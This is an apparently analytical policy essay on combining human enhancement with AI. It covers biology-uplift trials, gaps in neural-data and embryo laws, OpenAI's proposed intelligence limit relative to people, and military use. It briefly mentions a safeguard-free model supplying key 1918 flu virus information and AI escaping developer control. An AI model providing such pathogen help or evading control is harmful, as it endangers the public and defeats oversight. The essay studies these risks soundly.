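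The policy makes sense even if people will eventually develop everything that can be developed, because the order still matters. A vaccine, for example, is most useful if it is ready before the disease spreads. Bostrom also answers researchers who justify dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Their work is wasted effort if it doesn't make the discovery happen sooner, and if it does, not doing it would delay the discovery, where even a month could matter while defences are unfinished.

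Others have applied the same reasoning to ideas. *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, by Brian Tomasik, discusses Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's proposal that AI safety should advance faster than AI capabilities. Tomasik also suggests broader measures, such as improving philosophical understanding, which come closer than most technical proposals to the wisdom that Ord finds missing. The forum post *Differential technology development* introduces a paper that sorts technologies into those that raise risks, those that make a technology safer, those that defend against it and those that replace it with something less dangerous.

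General cognitive enhancement doesn't clearly belong in any of those categories, because it would speed up both dangerous and protective work. A selective programme like the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe is closer to the principle, because it would enhance safety researchers in particular.

Nielsen doubts that differential development is a well-defined category. He has heard thoughtful, well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, because they might put people on a more equal footing with superintelligence. Others call them "obviously" offensive, because companies or governments might use them to influence or dominate their users. He finds the same problem with missile shields, which seem purely defensive but may make a country feel safe enough to attack first. Even a vaccine can be used as a weapon if one side has it and denies it to the other.

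He concludes that people must judge a technology repeatedly, and from several independent points of view, because early design decisions can change that judgement. For brain interfaces, he asks who owns them, how centralised and secure they are, and whether one failure could affect every user. These questions are more useful than asking whether brain interfaces are good or bad overall.

Nielsen also criticises Bostrom's 2002 paper for dismissing bans too readily. A lock is worth having even though it does not stop a determined burglar. Public opposition did not end nuclear power, but it probably delayed or prevented some nuclear technologies by making them more expensive to develop. An imperfect ban on one method of enhancement or one kind of AI research might similarly gain time, even if it did not stop everyone.

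Markets will provide some of the necessary safety without a ban. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to make safer aircraft because passengers could see the danger. According to Nielsen, markets work much less well when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread across people who are not customers. Parents would probably notice if children from an embryo clinic were often ill, but they would have little reason to avoid a clinic whose children grew up healthy, brilliant and more likely to speed up dangerous research.

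### Testing people as developers test AI

AI developers can test for dangerous abilities without relying on a list of germs. Before releasing a model, they give it tasks that would help somebody carry out an attack, and they add safeguards or delay release if it does too well. They can run the same model thousands of times and try it with its safeguards switched off. The tests can miss abilities that appear only with better instructions or tools, but they provide some evidence before release.

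Enhanced people could not reasonably face the same treatment. A child born after embryo selection would be about 20 before anyone could measure their scientific ability, and no decent society would restrict their freedom for scoring too high. An ability test would also flag naturally brilliant people, who have the same right to study biology as everyone else. And people can hide their abilities or change their aims.

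Regulators could test the intervention instead of the person. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a new drug or interface or a placebo, then ask them to do harmless tasks that require the same skills as a dangerous one. If the enhanced group did much better, officials would have a reason to restrict the product or strengthen controls on materials before it went on sale. This would work for methods that affect adults, which are also the ones that could spread before institutions had time to adjust.

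The trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues in February 2026, shows what such a test might look like. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that could use only the internet. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

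The result counts against the claim that any novice with a chatbot from mid-2025 could easily do this work, but it does not show that AI gave no help. With so few successes, the usual calculation puts the effect on the success rate between a fall of 9 percentage points and a rise of 6, so the models could have nearly doubled it. The trial also cannot show what would happen with trained biologists, more time to practise, or newer models. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

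Nielsen describes an exercise by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group in which participants asked AI models how to obtain the 1918 pandemic flu virus. The ordinary models usually refused, but a version without safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. Nielsen notes that they could have found it in other ways, perhaps more slowly. Practical skill remains a barrier, because someone with good instructions may still fail in the lab. But an attacker who can hire a technician or, later, use a capable robot would not need a higher IQ or a chatbot to overcome that barrier.

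Neither study measures the interaction between enhancement and AI. That would require comparing people with neither, people with only an enhancer, people with only AI, and people with both. The results would show whether AI multiplies human skill or replaces it.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than Hong's. A trial needs about 870 people, split evenly between two groups, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes roughly four times as many, about 3,500. Drug companies run trials of that size when a valuable product depends on the result. A company selling an enhancer would have no commercial reason to measure how much its product helped people using AI to do something dangerous, so a government would probably have to require the trial or pay for it.

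## Do present rules cover enhancement and AI together?

No government appears to require trials that could measure how enhancement and AI interact. Legislators wrote the laws on implants, embryos and AI for separate purposes, mostly before anyone sold a product that combined the technologies. If no regulator has a duty to examine the combination, it is distinct in the third sense, as a regulatory gap.

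The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rules | What they cover | Who enforces them | Do they consider the combination? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and EU approval of medical devices | Safety and performance of implants | The FDA; national authorities in the EU | Only AI that is part of the device | In force |
| US state neural-data laws | Collection, use and sale of brain recordings | Mainly state attorneys general | Rarely | In force in at least four states |
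| California's AB 1883 | Employers' AI tools that collect neural data or infer emotions | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Yes, at work | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US MIND Act | A federal study of neural data | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would carry out the study | Yes | Proposed |
| UNESCO recommendation on neurotechnology | Ethical standards for research and use | Nobody; governments choose whether to follow it | Yes | Adopted November 2025, not binding |
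| Bans on germline editing | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Health regulators and criminal courts | No | In force in most countries that have a policy |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | AI that distorts behaviour and causes significant harm | National authorities | Yes, in its preamble | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Large-scale risks from general-purpose AI | European Commission | Not expressly | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
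| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks from the most advanced models | Mainly state attorneys general | No | California since January 2026; New York from 1 January 2027 |

### Implants and brain recordings

The FDA regulates implants even when they are sold to healthy people, because American law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to affect the structure or function of the body. The EU's device rules also cover equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull for non-medical purposes, and put it in the highest risk class.

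These reviews cover the device's own software, such as the decoder, but not separate programs that the patient uses through it. If a patient uses an approved implant to move a cursor and open a chatbot, the FDA treats the chatbot as an ordinary program, and its developer can replace the underlying model without telling the agency. If the same developer supplied a copilot that interpreted the patient's brain signals, the FDA would probably treat it as part of the device. Even then, reviewers would weigh the benefits and risks for the patient, and would have no reason to ask whether a patient who supervised an AI laboratory could still judge its systems independently.

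Neural-data laws deal with what happens to the recordings. The United States has no federal neural-data law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025). Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* reports that by early 2026 ten states had drafted bills and four had passed them, each with its own definitions. Colorado, which acted first, protects neural data as "biological data", a category limited to data that somebody uses, or intends to use, to identify a person. A company that used recordings to adjust its customers' moods without identifying them could argue that the law didn't apply.

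Even these protections may not last. In April 2026, House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, which would replace state data-privacy laws with a federal standard (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Only government officials could enforce the standard, so individuals could not sue.

California has gone furthest in regulating the two technologies together. Assembly Bill 1883, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from using AI-powered surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotional states, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). For instance, an employer could not make staff wear a headset that used AI to detect when their attention wandered. The civil penalty is at most $500 per violation. Courts can also award punitive damages and order an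 employer to stop, according to National Law Review's *California’s New Workplace Surveillance Law*. If each of 1,000 monitored workers counted as one violation, the civil penalty could reach $500,000, which a large company might accept as a cost of business.

AB 1883 covers brain technology and AI together, but it protects workers only from their employers. It would not help a worker who chose to join their own brain to an AI system and came to depend on it.

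The *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (MIND Act), a US Senate bill, would give the FTC $10 million and a year to study neural data, including how applying AI to it changes the risks, and to recommend rules. It would also require an assessment of whether the government should restrict exports and some commercial uses of neurotechnology, including its "integration with artificial intelligence systems". The bill's sponsors also warn that a single company might control the brain device, the AI system and the platform they run on.

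The bill would also restrict federal agencies' own use of neurotechnology, but the restrictions could take effect about two years and eight months after the law passed. The FTC's year would be followed by 180 days for guidance, 60 days to make the guidance binding and another year before the prohibition begins. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

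UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. UNESCO advises against using neurotechnology on children for non-medical purposes and against using it to monitor workers' productivity. It also discusses how AI makes neural data more revealing. Governments can ignore the recommendation without penalty. The United States, where Neuralink and Merge Labs are based, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

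### Edited embryos

Françoise Baylis and colleagues examined policies in 96 countries in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020). They found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. China made the practice a crime after He Jiankui's experiment. The United States relies on a clause that Congress has attached to annual spending laws since 2015, which prevents the FDA from considering applications for clinical trials of the practice. If Congress left the clause out one year, the FDA could consider them.

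None of these rules mentions AI, but a ban on starting the pregnancy still covers AI-assisted editing, because it applies whether a person or an AI system designed the edits. The ban doesn't cover embryo selection, because selection changes no genes. Parents in the United States can therefore buy intelligence scores for their embryos, and no agency considers how the resulting adults might affect the risk from AI. An agency probably couldn't, since nobody can know before birth whether a child will later speed up AI research, make it safer or do neither.

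### Manipulation and powerful models

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating influence through a brain interface. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour, if this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The preamble lists "machine-brain interfaces" as one possible means. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a game controlled by a headset that reads brain activity. The game secretly trains players' brains to reveal private information such as bank details.

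A regulator would have to prove each part of that definition. If an implant made millions of users slightly more favourable to one company over ten years, each change might be too small to count as significant harm. If an overseer lost the ability to notice an AI system's mistakes because a helpful interface always supplied the answer first, the interface might not have used any forbidden technique.

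The laws on the most powerful models address larger dangers. The EU's rules require developers to assess and reduce risks that could spread across society, and the code of practice that many of them follow includes harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks. A developer would need to consider that its model might have access to users' brains to assess manipulation properly, but nothing explicitly requires this. California's narrower law aims to prevent "catastrophic risk", such as a model that helps someone create a biological or nuclear weapon, according to LexisNexis' *CA’s New AI Safety Law & More* (2025). It also covers a model that escapes its developer's control, but not the earlier loss of people's independent judgement that might allow this.

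Developers voluntarily give the US federal government early access to their models. Lau and Frame (2026) report in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that in May 2026 the White House postponed an order that would have made the review process more formal but kept it voluntary.

Regulators already have some duty to consider AI that reads brain signals or uses an implant to manipulate people. But nobody has a clear duty to protect the independence of people who supervise AI, or to ask whether an enhancement and an AI system together make someone much more dangerous than either does alone.

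### OpenAI's limit relative to people

A recent proposal would make human ability a factor in AI regulation. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They want developers to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques increases "and as human capabilities grow". Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

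Linking the limit to people makes sense if the danger comes from AI that its supervisors cannot understand, because more capable supervisors could then safely handle more capable AI. But the link also removes the safety that enhancement would otherwise provide. Suppose people score 100 on some test of ability, AI is limited to twice that, and enhancement then raises people to 150. Under a fixed limit of 200, AI could now be at most a third more capable than people. Under the relative limit, developers could build AI that scores 300, which would again be twice as capable as people.

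### Whose ability counts

Altman and Brockman don't say whether "people" means average people, the best people or enhanced people. Suppose an average person solves 20 problems on a difficult test, the best unenhanced person solves 60 and a future enhanced person solves 90. A limit of twice human ability would then be 40, 120 or 180 problems.

The average seems too low to be what OpenAI means, because an AI system limited to 40 would be worse than the best people and could hardly count as superintelligence. But if the best person sets the limit, a single enhanced person could raise it from 120 to 180 for the whole world, although everybody else would be no better at understanding or controlling the resulting AI. If the purpose is control, the relevant people are those who supervise the system, and perhaps the least able group whose agreement is needed to keep it running.

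IQ scores could not supply the number. They measure how a person ranks against others, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Test designers also reset the average to 100 from time to time, so a limit based on average IQ would stay the same even if everyone became more intelligent.

### When AI help counts as human ability

The limit becomes circular if the measure of human ability includes help from AI. Suppose again that unaided people score 100 and that the limit is twice human ability. An AI system at the limit of 200 helps people score 150, which raises the limit to 300. If developers then build a system at the new limit and it helps people further, the limit rises again.

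The end result depends on how much of the AI's ability carries over to its users' scores. In the example, an AI system that scores 200 adds 50 points to a user's score, a quarter of its own. If it always adds a quarter, the limits change as follows.

| AI's score | Score of people using it | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 300 |
| 300 | 175 | 350 |
| 350 | 187.5 | 375 |
| approaching 400 | approaching 200 | approaching 400 |

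The process stops at 400, four times unaided human ability instead of twice. More generally, if the AI adds a share k of its score A, the limit is 2 × (100 + kA). A system that has reached its own limit satisfies

A = 2 × (100 + kA), which gives A = 200 / (1 − 2k).

With k at 0.4, the limit settles at 1,000. If k is 0.5 or more, the limit keeps rising, because every improvement in AI raises it by at least as much. A person who copied the AI's answers would score as well as the AI, so a rule that counted such scores would never stop anything.

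OpenAI could avoid the circle by testing people without AI, or with only a fixed set of older tools, but it hasn't said that it would. In an earlier publication, quoted in an article reposted on europe.pub, it described a future in which AI outperforms "the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". That standard includes AI assistance, but OpenAI was describing superintelligence there, not setting a limit on it.

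Brain-computer interfaces make the choice harder, because a test supervisor could not simply take an implant away from someone who depended on it. Whether that person's score counted as human ability would affect how powerful AI could become. OpenAI has an interest in this question because it is the largest investor in Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Altman would not invest his own money, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes brain interfaces as a way for anyone to "seamlessly interact with AI". Nothing public suggests that OpenAI wrote its proposal with Merge Labs in mind, but an independent body would be better placed to decide how to measure people.

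### The proposed yardstick

OpenAI suggests measuring AI partly by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had explained eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. If it gives the token that actually comes next a probability p, its average error over N tokens is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

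Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. A model that OpenAI credits with groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%. Pachocki expects new, unpredictable abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI better.

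People don't fit naturally on this scale. OpenAI's published figures come from predicting its internal code, and nobody has tested people on that. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, 2022) tested people on ordinary web text, and even small models did better. On this measure AI overtook people years ago, long before it was better than them at research. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and any comparison with people would have to come from those other evaluations.

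Perplexity can also miss large gains in ability. Pachocki concedes that letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it far more capable but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and that scores from different companies are hard to compare. He still considers perplexity useful. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between those two models.

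The proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey it, and what would happen if one broke it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman called it a high-level idea and wrote that "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

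OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about inspection. It suggested limiting how much AI could improve each year and creating an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect the most powerful projects. A yearly limit doesn't depend on human ability, so it avoids the circle, but the permitted level of AI capability would keep rising whether or not people became better at supervising AI. The most useful part of the 2026 proposal may be the test for passing the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what the models do. Regulators could check this directly by hiding harmful behaviour in a model and seeing how often supervisors find it, without first deciding how intelligent people are. If enhanced supervisors found more of it, that would justify a higher limit.

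### Military competition

Armed forces have strong reasons to combine enhancement with AI, and many of the rules above do not apply to them. In *Human Augmentation* (2021), defence planners from the British Ministry of Defence and the German armed forces expect augmentation to bind people and machines together, and the advantage in future wars to go to whoever best integrates the two. They treat the person as a "platform", like a ship or an aircraft, that a military can equip and improve, and they discuss drugs, exoskeletons, genetic changes and brain interfaces. They suggest that countries that hold back may lose influence and security to those that don't, so national interest might eventually decide whether augmentation is adopted, whatever people think of the ethics. The study informs long-term planning and does not set policy in either country.

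The paper calls for armed forces to join the ethical debate early, and some have. France's defence ethics committee advised in 2020 against any enhancement that would reduce a soldier's control over the use of force. This is one of the few official statements that seek to protect a person's judgement as well as their health. NATO's first strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement, adopted in 2024, sets out principles for responsible use but also aims to keep the allies ahead of their rivals and protect them against rivals' enhancements.

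Military use of AI is already past the planning stage. Lau and Frame report that in May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their systems on highly classified networks. More than 600 Google employees had asked their company to refuse. No armed force is known to have connected healthy soldiers' brains to such systems, but one that wanted to would face few legal obstacles. The EU AI Act excludes AI used only for military purposes. California's AB 1883 exempts monitoring by employers developing military products, to the extent that federal law or a binding federal contract makes it reasonably necessary. The MIND Act would cover the Pentagon's use of neurotechnology, but its definition of an agency, taken from existing law, excludes military authority exercised in the field in time of war.

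Consent is also weaker in an army. A soldier who may legally refuse an implant might still accept it to keep a post or win a promotion, and the US president can sometimes waive a soldier's right to refuse an experimental drug. Many countries have promised under the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol to review whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful. Such a review could examine an AI system together with the enhanced soldier who operates it, but lawyers disagree about whether an enhancement counts as a weapon or a method of warfare. Even if it does, the review would cover compliance with the laws of war, not whether the operator could still overrule the AI.

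An international agreement would be difficult to verify because an army could hide a drug programme in an ordinary clinic, so each side would have reason to assume that the other was cheating. A narrower agreement might still work. For example, rival states could promise that people authorised to launch nuclear weapons will not have brain interfaces connected to AI. Each state would benefit from keeping the promise even if the other broke it, because a launch officer whose judgement depended on a hackable device would endanger their own country.

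### One regulator or several

A single regulator for enhancement and AI could follow a product from the laboratory to its latest software update, so no agency could claim that a risk was another's responsibility. It could also employ neuroscientists and AI specialists together. But it would have to oversee technologies as different as embryo selection and chatbots, which have almost nothing in common. Creating it would take years, and because few combined products exist, officials would have to write detailed rules for devices that might never appear. The companies it regulated would probably know far more than it did and could influence it from the start. It would also have no power over armed forces unless governments gave up their usual exemptions.

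Extending the present rules is the better choice for now, because the gaps are specific and can be addressed without a new agency. The FDA could require a new review whenever an outside AI model gains the ability to choose how an implant stimulates the brain. States could protect neural data that companies use to influence people, as well as neural data that identifies people. The laws on powerful models could require developers to consider what their systems could do through a brain interface, and to show that the people who approve a launch do not depend on the system they are judging.

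Treatments that combine a drug with a device, such as a stent that releases medicine into an artery, show how separate regulators can share one product. In 2002 Congress told the FDA to create an office that assigns each of these treatments to a lead department, which consults the others. A similar office could send a brain interface that relies on a powerful AI model to both the FDA and the government's AI testers, and make one of them responsible for the final decision. The United States would first have to make testing of such models compulsory, because the AI testers cannot review a model that its developer declines to submit.
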